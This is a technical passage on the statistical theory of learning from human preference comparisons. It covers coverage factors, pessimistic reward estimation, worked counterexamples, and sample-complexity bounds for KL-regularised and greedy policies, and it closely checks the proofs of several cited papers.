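Under a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on its average features, φ̄(π) = E[φ(s,a)], with prompts drawn from ρ and responses from π. The true value is ⟨θ*, φ̄(π)⟩ and the proxy value is ⟨θ̂, φ̄(π)⟩. Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open, so Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed reference vector v from the features, which amounts to scoring every policy relative to a baseline. The proxy's error about a policy is then ⟨Δ, φ̄(π) − v⟩, where Δ = θ̂ − θ* as before, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

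|⟨Δ, φ̄(π) − v⟩| ≤ ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} · Λ(π), where Λ(π) = ‖(Σ+λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π) − v)‖

The concentration bound in the previous section limits ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI}. The other term, Λ(π), is the coverage factor. Suppose the two responses differ by φ̄(π) − v in a fraction p of the comparisons, and in perpendicular directions in the rest. With λ = 0, the coverage factor is 1/√p, so the error bound shrinks like 1/√(pn), where pn counts only the comparisons that differ by φ̄(π) − v.

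Zhu and colleagues show why v is needed using an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The responses share the first feature, so it cancels in every comparison, and Σ has a 1 for the second feature and zeros elsewhere. If v = 0, the coverage factor of the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1+λ)), which grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the comparisons contain all the information needed to choose between the two responses. Setting v to the second response's features cancels the shared feature and reduces the factor to 1/√(1+λ), which is below 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

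### Covering every policy or only the best one

The loss of the plug-in policy π̂ is at most the inner product of θ* − θ̂ with φ̄(π*) − φ̄(π̂). Applying the inequality to each policy gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} · (Λ(π*) + Λ(π̂))

Λ(π*) depends only on the task and the compared pairs, but Λ(π̂) also depends on the noise in the labels, because that noise affects which policy training produces. A guarantee made in advance must therefore bound the coverage factor of every policy. If no factor exceeds some number Λ, as happens, for example, when every direction has plenty of data, the loss is at most 2Λ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} and the plug-in policy is safe.

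Theorists call this all-policy coverage, and they call a limit on Λ(π*) alone single-policy coverage. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, define both for the tabular case, where responses share no features. If π_data is the distribution that produced the compared responses, their single-policy coefficient is

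C* = the average over prompts of Σ_a π*(a|s)² / π_data(a|s)

and the all-policy coefficient replaces π* with whichever policy makes this largest. Take the earlier example in which the data source produces responses A and B with probability 0.495 each and C with probability 0.01. A is the best response, so C* is about 2. The all-policy coefficient is 100, because a policy might always choose C. For a language model it is astronomically large, since some strings of words almost never occur.

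### A counterexample with four actions

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and four actions, with true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every action. They include it only so that the weights can sum to zero, as their proofs require.

| Action | Features | True reward | Proxy reward after a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
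| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Labelers compare actions 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 once. The n − 1 comparisons give evidence only about the second weight, so all the evidence about the first weight comes from the single comparison of actions 2 and 3.

Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model a labeler prefers action 2 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If the labeler does prefer action 2, the likelihood rises with the first weight until the weight vector reaches its length limit. With a limit of B = 2 and a large n, the fitted weights are about 1.36 and 0.1, while the true weights are −1 and 0.1. The greedy policy then picks action 1 and loses 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1. If noise makes the second fitted weight negative, the policy picks action 2 and loses 1.1.

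More data of the same kind does not help, because it adds comparisons of action 1 with action 2 and none of action 2 with action 3. The weighted error ‖Δ‖_Σ still satisfies the concentration bound. The first weight is wrong by about 2.36, but its direction accounts for only one comparison in n, so ‖Δ‖_Σ is about 2.36/√n and goes to zero. The coverage factor of action 1 relative to action 3 is about √n, so the product of the two stays at 2.36, which equals the proxy's overestimate of action 1.

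According to the theorem, the plug-in policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but the written proof covers only n above 500. The proof also requires action 2 to win at least 45 percent of its comparisons with action 1, which is unnecessary. Subtracting action 4's features from action 1's gives (1,0,0), as does subtracting action 3's from action 2's. A positive first weight therefore ranks action 1 above action 4 and action 2 above action 3, whatever the second weight is. After a misleading answer, only the length limit can keep the first weight from being positive, and only if action 1 wins nearly all its comparisons by luck. The probability of that is highest at n = 7, where it is about 2 percent. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

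### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Pessimistic maximum likelihood keeps the same fitted weights but changes how training uses them. Let f be the radius of the confidence set around θ̂. The method scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set give it, and picks the policy with the highest score:

J_low(π) = min over θ in the confidence set of ⟨θ, φ̄(π) − v⟩ = ⟨θ̂, φ̄(π) − v⟩ − f · Λ(π)

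The last step minimizes a linear function over an ellipsoid and ignores the limit B on the length of the weights. Ignoring this limit can only lower the score and does not invalidate the proof. The result is the proxy value minus a penalty proportional to the coverage factor.

The guarantee uses the decomposition from the first section, with J_low in place of the proxy value. Write J_v(π) for the true value relative to v, and π̂ now for the pessimistic policy. If the confidence set contains θ*, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, then

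J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J_v(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J_v(π̂)]
≤ J_v(π*) − J_low(π*)
≤ 2f · Λ(π*)

The middle bracket cannot be positive because π̂ has the highest J_low. The last cannot be positive because θ* is among the weights that J_low minimises over. In the first bracket, θ* and the worst-case weights both lie within f of θ̂, which gives the factor of 2. Because pessimism removes the overestimate of the learned policy, the data no longer need to cover every policy. The same argument holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well.

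In the four-action example, let v be the feature vector of action 3, which is 0. Dropping the unused third feature makes Σ invertible, so λ can be zero. The weight limits keep the compared gaps below about 1.6, so γ is about 0.137. At 95 percent confidence, the constant-free bound of the previous section then gives a radius of about 26.3/√n. The penalties f·Λ are as follows.

| Action | Coverage factor | Penalty, n = 100 | Penalty, n = 10,000 | Penalty, n = 1,000,000 |
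|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(n + n/(n−1)) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 2 | √n | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | √(n/(n−1)) | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.026 |

The radius shrinks like 1/√n, but the coverage factors of actions 1 and 2 grow like √n, so the penalties on these actions stay constant and far exceed any reward they could get under the proxy. The penalty on action 4 shrinks like 1/√n because its coverage factor tends to 1. (Zhu and colleagues print this factor as n/(n−1), which is the square of the correct value but has the same limit.) The method picks action 3 and loses 0.1 until n passes roughly 69,000, when action 4's penalty falls below its fitted reward of about 0.1. It then picks action 4 and loses nothing.

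This success depends on the choice of v. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy. That is true of the plug-in policy but not of the pessimistic one, because v also enters the penalty. Their own rule of thumb would set v to the features of action 2, which takes part in every comparison. Actions 3 and 4 would then carry the penalty of about 26, and the method would pick action 1 or 2 and lose about 1 every time, whatever the single answer was. This does not contradict the theorem, because the coverage factor of action 4 relative to this v grows like √n, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. For comparison data, single-policy coverage therefore means coverage of the difference between the best policy and a chosen baseline.

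### The matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. Consider all problems in which the best policy's coverage factor, with v = 0, is at most Λ. For d > 6 and Λ ≥ 2, they construct features for which every method of choosing a policy has, on some problem in the family, a loss of at least

C · Λ · √(d/n)

where C is again a constant.

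The construction uses d/3 equally likely prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, response 1 is either better or worse than response 2 by a small amount ε. Labelers usually compare response 2 with response 3, and compare response 1 with response 3 in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases. Each prompt therefore gets about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that involve response 1. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, so if ε is about Λ√(d/n), any method will guess wrong on a constant fraction of the prompts and lose ε on each.

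The upper bound has the same dependence on Λ, d and n, so pessimistic maximum likelihood is optimal up to constants when rewards are bounded. The lower bound does not contain 1/γ, so it leaves open whether the exponential dependence on reward size is necessary. The theorem states that the lower bound requires n of order dΛ², but the proof keeps ε below 1/(6d), which requires n above 12d³Λ².

### Tasks with many steps

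In a task with many steps, labelers may compare two whole trajectories that start from the same state. If they judge by total reward, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the difference in total reward, and a trajectory's features are the sum of the features from each step. The earlier proofs then still hold, with the summed features in Σ and the policy's expected total features in Λ(π).

Calculating those expected features requires knowing how actions change the state. This is known for a language model whose actions are word fragments, because the next state is the text so far plus the new fragment. But reward gaps can grow with the number of steps H, so the exponent 2LB in γ becomes 2HLB. With LB = 1, γ falls from 0.105 for one step to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for ten steps.

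Labelers may instead compare two single actions in the same state, judging each by the total reward that would follow. Zhu and colleagues assume that the labeler imagines optimal play afterwards, so the comparisons reveal Q*, the expected total reward of taking an action and then acting optimally. If the data cover every direction, choosing the action with the highest fitted Q* in each state gives a good policy.

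Pessimism is hard here because it needs a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, including policies that play badly later. Suppose one move guarantees a reward of 0.5. A second move leads to a position where one reply earns 1 and another earns 0, and no labeler has compared the replies. Labelers rightly prefer the second move, so the data can show that its Q* is close to 1. But a policy that makes this move and then picks the wrong reply earns 0. A lower confidence bound on Q* can therefore exceed what a given policy will earn. Zhu and colleagues leave pessimism for single-action comparisons as an open problem.

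### Pessimism without an explicit confidence set

Nobody can compute the ellipsoid when the reward model is a whole neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to substitutes from offline reinforcement learning, and they see OpenAI's KL penalty as another substitute. More recent methods build pessimism into the fitting.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add a term to the loss when fitting the reward. Let ℓ(r) be the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, summed over the data, and J*(r) the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Their method, VPO, chooses

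r̂ = argmin over r of { ℓ(r) + α · J*(r) }

and then trains the policy on r̂. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, VPO favours those that promise little. Without a fixed zero point, lowering every reward would reduce J*(r) at no cost, so Cen and colleagues require r to average zero under some calibration distribution π_cal.

VPO is pessimistic because J*(r) is itself a maximum over policies, so fitting solves a min–max problem. The objective is convex in r and strongly concave in the policy, which allows the order to be swapped. The trained policy therefore also solves

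max over π of min over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α }

This method scores each policy under an unfavourable reward, with a penalty for rewards that fit the data badly. The penalty replaces a confidence set, so there is no need to calculate the set's size.

VPO also avoids computing J*(r). In the first section's closed form, r minus (1/η)·log(π_r/π_ref) equals (1/η)·log Z(s), where π_r is the best policy for r. This does not depend on the response, so one can average it over responses from π_cal, under which r averages zero. That leaves

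J*(r) = −(1/η) · E_{π_cal}[log(π_r/π_ref)]

VPO is therefore direct preference optimization plus a term that raises the probability of responses from π_cal.

In the example with A, B and C, labelers compared only A with B, and the plug-in policy could give C a probability of 76 percent at η = 3. The comparisons constrain only the ratio between A's and B's probabilities, so under VPO the extra term alone determines the probability of C. If π_cal is the reference policy, C keeps its original probability of 1 percent, provided the limit on the weights allows it.

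The guarantee for VPO is weaker than the one for pessimistic maximum likelihood. For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove a loss of order 1/√n, but their constants include

κ_D = ‖φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(π_cal)‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

which is the coverage factor of the learned policy with v set to the average features of π_cal. If a direction that matters has no data, κ_D can grow like √n, and the bound, which contains κ_D²/√n, increases with n. Barla and colleagues accordingly class this as an all-policy guarantee. They credit a very similar method, direct preference optimization with added supervised fine-tuning, with a single-policy guarantee, so the extra term may come from the proof rather than from VPO.

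That guarantee, however, applies only if developers know the distribution that produced the compared responses or have a policy that this distribution covers well. Often neither is true. The UltraFeedback dataset, for instance, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, does not need this knowledge. It splits the comparisons into L subsets and fits a policy to each using a cautious version of direct preference optimization, which counts w wins in m comparisons as a win rate of w/(m+2). Each policy implies a reward. PEPO gives these rewards a common zero point by subtracting the average over responses from the other subsets, then takes the lowest reward for each response. If each of L independent estimates is too low with probability at least 1/4, the lowest of them is too high with probability at most (3/4)^L.

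With L = (7/2)·log(|X||A|²/δ), rounded up, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a loss of at most order

√( C* · e^R · |X||A|² · log(1/δ) / n )

up to logarithms and powers of R, the largest reward. When the KL charge is heavy, a second bound that shrinks like 1/n can be smaller. Both need only single-policy coverage. But they apply only to the tabular case, and for a language model |A| counts every possible text, so they say nothing useful about a real system. The formula for L asks for 19 policies even with one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, whereas Barla and colleagues found two or three enough in their language-model tests. PEPO also never produces a single trained network. To generate a response, it draws from one of the policies and accepts or rejects the draw according to how far the others agree, which takes longer the more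 they disagree.

A distributional reward model gives a probability distribution p for each response's reward instead of a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number training should then use. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution q but pays a KL charge for changing it. The worst outcome is

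r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p) } = −(1/η) · log E_p[e^(−ηr)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals exactly μ − ησ²/2, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Engineers already use this rule for ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained to do the same job. The formula also includes two other rules they use. It approaches the ensemble's average score as η goes to zero, and the lowest score as η grows without limit.

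For other distributions, the variance rule can be inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. At η = 4, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the variance rule gives −1.48, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for the reward but do not prove that the resulting policy is good. The three-line proof above does not apply directly, because it needs a score that almost never exceeds the true value. When σ is below 2/η, the normal formula subtracts less than one standard deviation, so it will often overestimate the true value. Hahami and colleagues use the same η for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, which leaves one less setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two can differ. They also stress that σ must track the model's real errors,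 which it may not do if the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes. Because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, the members also need a common baseline before their disagreement is meaningful.

### Good responses that the data cover poorly

Zhu and colleagues describe pessimism as penalising rarely seen responses that lie away from the low-dimensional surface of meaningful text. That is reassuring if most such responses are gibberish, but pessimism may still reject an excellent response merely because labelers rarely saw it.

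With linear rewards, a pessimistic method does not reject a response just because it is rare in the comparison data. In the counterexample, the method eventually picks action 4 even though no labeler compares it, because comparisons of actions 1 and 2 give information about the only feature that separates action 4 from action 3. In the tabular case, responses share no features, so comparisons of other responses give no information about one that labelers have never seen.

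The objection is reasonable when the data cover the difference from the baseline poorly. Suppose the first true weight in the counterexample is +1 instead of −1, and the third is −1.1 so that the weights still sum to zero. Actions 1 and 2 are then worth 1.1 and 1.0, while 3 and 4 are still worth 0 and 0.1. With v = 0, the pessimistic policy still avoids actions 1 and 2, so it loses at least 1 every time, however large n is. The plug-in policy loses that much only when the single answer is misleading, which happens about 27 percent of the time. If both versions of the problem were equally likely and n were large, the plug-in policy would lose 0.27 on average and the pessimistic policy 0.5.

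So pessimism isn't always the better choice. It makes sense when there is independent reason to think the baseline is good, as there may be for a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Otherwise it is better to collect the missing comparisons. With m comparisons of actions 2 and 3 instead of one, the penalty on actions 1 and 2 falls to about 26.3/√m, regardless of n. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing such pairs by asking labelers to compare the two responses whose feature difference z has the largest ‖z‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

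## Proofs for policies kept near a reference policy

Language-model developers rarely compute a pessimistic score. They use the fitted reward as is and add a KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty makes the loss proportional to the square of the error in the reward. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks much more slowly as comparisons accumulate.

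### Why the loss is quadratic

Let π*_η, proportional to π_ref · exp(η r*), be the best policy for the penalised objective with the true reward. By the identity in the first section, any other policy falls short of it by 1/η times the KL divergence between them. For the plug-in policy π̂ this gives

J(π*_η) − J(π̂) = (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π*_η)

averaged over prompts, where J includes the penalty.

To bring in the reward error, move gradually from one reward to the other. For u between 0 and 1, let r_u = r* + u(r̂ − r*), and let π_u be the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(η r_u). This path starts at π*_η and ends at π̂. For a single prompt, let A(u) be the logarithm of the average of exp(η r_u) over the reference policy. Differentiating twice gives

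A′(u) = η · E_u[r̂ − r*] and A″(u) = η² · Var_u(r̂ − r*)

where the mean and variance are over responses from π_u. The log-ratio of π̂ to π*_η is η(r̂ − r*) − A(1) + A(0). Averaging it over responses from π̂ and integrating by parts gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π*_η) = A′(1) − [A(1) − A(0)] = ∫₀¹ u · A″(u) du

and therefore

J(π*_η) − J(π̂) = η · ∫₀¹ u · Var_u(r̂ − r*) du

again averaged over prompts. A variance grows with the square of the error, and it ignores any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, which is the part that comparisons cannot determine.

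Zhao and colleagues state the equality with the variance at one intermediate point of the path, but they omit the factor u, which lies between 0 and 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this factor. The omission doesn't affect the theorems, because both papers use only the inequality, which holds with or without the factor.

Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, η = 1, and the proxy reward is 0.2 higher for one of them. The plug-in policy produces that response 55 percent of the time instead of 50. The variance of the error is close to 0.01 all along the path, and u integrates to ½, so the loss is about 0.005. (The printed equality would give 0.01.) Halving the proxy gap to 0.1 quarters the loss to about 0.00125. Expected true reward is unchanged because both responses are equally good, so the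 loss is entirely the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

A greedy policy can do much worse. Suppose one response is worse than the other by g/2 but the proxy rates it g/2 better, so the proxy's error in the gap is g. The greedy policy picks the worse response and loses g/2. With equal reference probabilities, the penalised loss is (g/2) · tanh(ηg/4).

| Policy | Loss, g = 0.2 | Loss, g = 0.1 | Effect of halving the error |
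|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, η = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 4.0 times smaller |
| Penalised, η = 10 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 3.8 times smaller |
| Penalised, η = 100 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 2.0 times smaller |
| Greedy, no penalty | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2.0 times smaller |

When ηg is small, the loss is close to ηg²/8. Once ηg is well above 4, the penalty has little effect and the loss is linear again.

### Fewer comparisons for the same loss

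For linear rewards, the quadratic formula connects directly to the bound on the weight error. The variance of r̂ − r* under π_u is the squared weighted norm of θ̂ − θ*, measured through the covariance of the features under π_u. If labelers compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, the data covariance Σ of a large dataset is close to twice the reference policy's own feature covariance. Suppose also that no policy on the path gives a response more than k times its reference probability. Then

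J(π*_η) − J(π̂) ≤ (ηk/4) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ

up to the sampling error in Σ. The concentration bound makes the squared norm of order d/n, so the loss is of order d/n too. The bounds without a penalty were of order √(d/n). A loss of at most ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε², and reducing the loss tenfold takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

Zhao and colleagues prove this rate for any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Their bounds replace the number of weights, d, with log N, where N is roughly the number of distinguishable functions in the class. They measure coverage by a coefficient D, which is based on the difference between two candidate rewards after removing a constant for each prompt. D² is the largest possible ratio of the square of this difference on a single response to its variance under the reference policy. A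 large D means that the difference can be small on nearly every response the reference policy produces but large on a rare one. For linear rewards, a well-chosen reference policy reduces D² to order d.

Their method collects comparisons in two stages. Labelers first compare m pairs of responses from the reference policy, and a reward fitted to these labels produces an intermediate policy. Labelers then compare n pairs from the intermediate policy, and the final reward fits both sets of labels. Up to constants, the required numbers are

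m = η²D² · e^B · log(N/δ) and n = (η/ε) · e^B · log(N/δ)

where B here limits the size of the reward itself. The factor e^B comes from the logistic formula, as in the earlier bounds, so the KL penalty does not make large rewards any easier to learn.

The first stage only has to bring the reward error below 1/η on every response, a target that does not depend on ε. Every policy on the path then gives each response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times its probability under the intermediate policy, so the second batch covers the whole path. D² therefore adds to the sample size instead of multiplying it. With η = 1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring common factors, the sum is 200 and the product would be 10,000. In a simulation with five responses and a uniform reference policy, splitting the labels evenly between the two stages gave a much smaller loss than drawing every pair from the reference policy.

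### Why the plug-in policy can do without pessimism

The two-stage method already trains on the fitted reward without adjusting it, but it needs a second round of labels. Wu and colleagues prove that a single fixed dataset is enough for the 1/ε rate, again without pessimism. They also show that developers who collect labels round by round don't need optimism, which adds a bonus to uncertain responses so that labelers see more of them.

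The reason is a limit on how far the penalty lets any policy move. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does its average Z. Every candidate policy therefore satisfies

e^(−η) ≤ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ≤ e^η

A greedy policy without a penalty has no such limit. It can put all its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion tries. Under the penalty with η = 1 and rewards that span at most one unit, that response's probability stays below three in a billion, so even a badly wrong reward for it does almost no harm. The limit depends on η times the range of the rewards. In the first section's example with three responses, the probability of response C rose from 1 percent to about 7 percent at η = 1, more than a factor of e, because the proxy rewards spanned 2.7 units.

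For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of comparisons reaches

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

C measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and it equals 1 if both responses in each comparison come from that policy. Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, but the data must cover the reference policy, not the best one. No candidate policy gives a response more than e^η times its probability under the reference policy, so data that cover the reference policy cover every candidate.

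The exponential factor is a serious limitation. With C = 1, a million candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1, 3 billion at η = 5 and 130 trillion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this growth is necessary. The two-stage method has no such factor because its second batch comes from a policy already close to the target, but the number of comparisons it needs depends on D.

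To learn round by round, Wu and colleagues draw one response from the current plug-in policy and the other from the reference policy, then refit the reward after each label. Regret, the total loss over T rounds, grows like log T. In their simulation with six responses, five-dimensional prompts and η = 1, the plug-in method's regret grew at about the same rate as that of two optimistic versions but ended slightly higher.

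The same paper extends both results to preferences that no reward function can describe, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal then becomes a policy that no other policy beats. The fixed-dataset bound in this setting contains e^(8η).

### Exploration without a bonus

The round-by-round bound of Wu and colleagues also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can keep surprising a learner who has fitted everything seen so far. It can be very large for a rich class of reward functions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For Bradley–Terry comparisons they prove a regret of order

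η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ)

with the same algorithm. Their proof uses the limit on probabilities a second time. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on every response, so data from each earlier round cover whatever the current policy does. After t rounds the average squared error is of order e^(2η)/t, and adding up 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

A method with an exploration bonus has regret of order η times the eluder dimension, without the exponential factor. The plug-in method therefore has the better bound only when e^(2η) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. At T = 5,000 rounds, e^(2η) · log T is about 63 for η = 1 and about 190,000 for η = 5.

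Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, in which the learner observed noisy rewards directly. They varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. The plug-in method had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but the method with a bonus had lower regret at large η. As η grows, the plug-in policy concentrates on whichever response currently looks best and may stop sampling the alternatives that would correct a mistake.

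### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even the 1/ε rate understates how fast a fitted reward becomes useful. The penalised loss reaches zero only when every probability in the policy is right, but many applications need just the best response. For example, a system may generate several answers and return the highest-scoring one. Kang therefore measures the true reward lost by picking the response that the fitted reward ranks first.

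By this measure, the expected loss from a fixed dataset falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. When there is a clear winner, the fitted reward only needs to get the ranking right. The probability of a wrong ranking falls exponentially with more comparisons, just as the probability that a biased coin lands mostly on its less likely side falls with more tosses.

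The theorem assumes, however, that every candidate reward has a single best response on almost every prompt, ahead of all others by some fixed margin. This excludes ordinary linear rewards. If two weight vectors favour different responses to the same prompt, some weight vector on the line between them produces a tie for best response. A ball of weights around zero, as in the earlier proofs, also contains the zero vector, under which all responses tie. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class in his simulation breaks the assumption because it includes the zero vector.

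The simulation still shows the predicted pattern. On a problem much like that of Wu and colleagues, with up to 1,000 comparisons and 200 repetitions, an exponential curve fits the decline better than one proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale). But Kang searched through randomly generated problems until he found one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The decline would be slower in problems where the best response leads only narrowly on some prompts.

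### Reversing the KL divergence

Some training methods replace the usual penalty with KL(π_ref ‖ π), known as forward KL, which averages over responses from the reference policy and mainly penalises dropping responses that the reference policy produces. The best policy is then

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) / (η · (λ_s − r(s,a)))

where λ_s is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under this formula, a response's probability can exceed e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.001 to a response with reward 1, and the only other response has reward 0. At η = 2, the usual penalty raises the rare response's probability to about 0.7 percent, whereas the forward penalty raises it to about 50 percent. A proxy that wrongly favoured the rare response could therefore do far more damage, and the argument for trusting the plug-in policy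 no longer holds.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimism to obtain a rate of 1/ε for forward KL. In the tabular case, the method subtracts a penalty from each response's average observed reward, then optimises as usual. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The data need to cover only the best policy. Earlier work reached 1/ε², and a matching lower bound shows that 1/ε is the best possible rate. But the learner is trained on numerical rewards, so the result does not directly cover human comparisons.

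### What a small penalised loss leaves open

All the fast rates for KL penalties concern the penalised objective. The resulting policy's average true reward can still fall short of that of π*_η by an amount linear in the error. Suppose one response is better than the other by 1, the gap is 0.8 under the proxy, η = 1, and the reference probabilities are equal. The plug-in policy picks the better response 69.0 percent of the time, while π*_η picks it 73.1 percent of the time.

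| Proxy gap (true gap = 1) | Penalised loss | Shortfall in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0042 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.020 |

Halving the error quarters the penalised loss but only halves the shortfall in true reward. The two can differ because the plug-in policy stays closer to the reference policy, and the smaller KL penalty offsets most of the lost reward. This offset is a benefit only if closeness to the reference policy is valuable in itself. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the proxy, the shortfall in true reward is the right measure of the loss.

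Even π*_η, which uses the true reward, keeps some probability on worse responses. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward gap between them is the one that makes the shortfall largest, the expected reward of π*_η is about 0.28/η below the reward of the better response. To bring this shortfall below ε, η must be at least about 0.28/ε. A sample size of order η/ε then becomes order 1/ε², the same as without a penalty.

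The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues shows that this is no accident of the proofs. For η above 4 and ε below 1/256, they construct problems on which every method needs at least

a constant times min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

comparisons. The construction has many prompts with two responses each, one of them better by a small amount c. Finding out which is better takes about 1/c² comparisons per prompt. A wrong guess costs about ηc² under a strong penalty and about c under a weak one. Setting the cost to ε gives η/ε in one case and 1/ε² in the other, with the change at η = 1/ε. For a target loss of 0.001, the fast rate therefore ends at η of about 1,000. The lower bound for forward KL changes in the same way.

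The slow rates for unpenalised greedy choice are consistent with the fast rates for penalised policies, because removing the penalty amounts to letting η grow without limit, which makes the guarantees for the plug-in policy vacuous.

A strong penalty does not make up for missing data either. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action counterexample, with a uniform reference policy and η = 1, a misleading answer to the one decisive comparison still lowers the plug-in policy's penalised value by about 0.60, however large n is. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not apply because the data do not cover the reference policy. If labelers compared pairs drawn from that policy, the number of informative comparisons would grow in proportion to n.

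### Finite prompts, shifted responses and clipped penalties

The proofs so far assume that training finds the exact maximiser of the penalised objective. In practice, training only estimates that objective from a limited set of prompts and a few sampled responses to each. Engineers also often clip the KL term, because a few responses with extreme log-ratios can destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between the score measured during training and the policy's true penalised value, and splits this difference into sampling error, reward shift and clipping error.

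Suppose there are n prompts with K responses each, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each log-ratio is clipped to the range from −τ to τ. For a policy chosen before drawing the prompts, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1 + 2τ/η) · [ √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ]

More responses per prompt shrink only the second term. With η = 10, τ = 10 and 95 percent confidence, 10,000 prompts with four responses each give a bound of 0.067. The same 40,000 responses spread over 40,000 prompts give 0.044. A trained policy depends on the prompts it has seen, so Tang and colleagues extend the result with PAC-Bayes methods, which give a looser bound the further training moves the policy's parameters from a distribution fixed in advance.

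Reward shift is the error that arises because the policy's responses differ from those used to fit the reward. It is at most

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square reward error on the fitting data)

where χ² is a divergence between the two distributions of prompts and responses. If the fitting data come from the reference policy and the prompts are the same, the multiplier is the square root of the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy. In the example with A, B and C, this is about 1.3 for the plug-in policy at η = 1 and 7.6 at η = 3. The error on the fitting data is itself typically unobservable, as Tang and colleagues note.

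This bound is linear in the reward error, while the loss under a KL penalty is quadratic. The two results are consistent because they concern different quantities. Tang and colleagues bound how inaccurately the training score measures the value of one policy, and an error in the reward changes that score directly. The quadratic formula compares two policies near the maximum of the objective, where the objective is flat, so small moves away from the maximum lower it only slightly. A training run can therefore produce a good policy with a misleading training score.

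The clipping error equals 1/η times the average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio. Raising the threshold τ reduces this error but increases the sampling error through the factor 1 + 2τ/η. More data cannot remove the clipping error, because clipping changes the training objective. Tang and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent analysis from January 2026, which has no clipping error because it assumes linear rewards and an exactly computed KL penalty.

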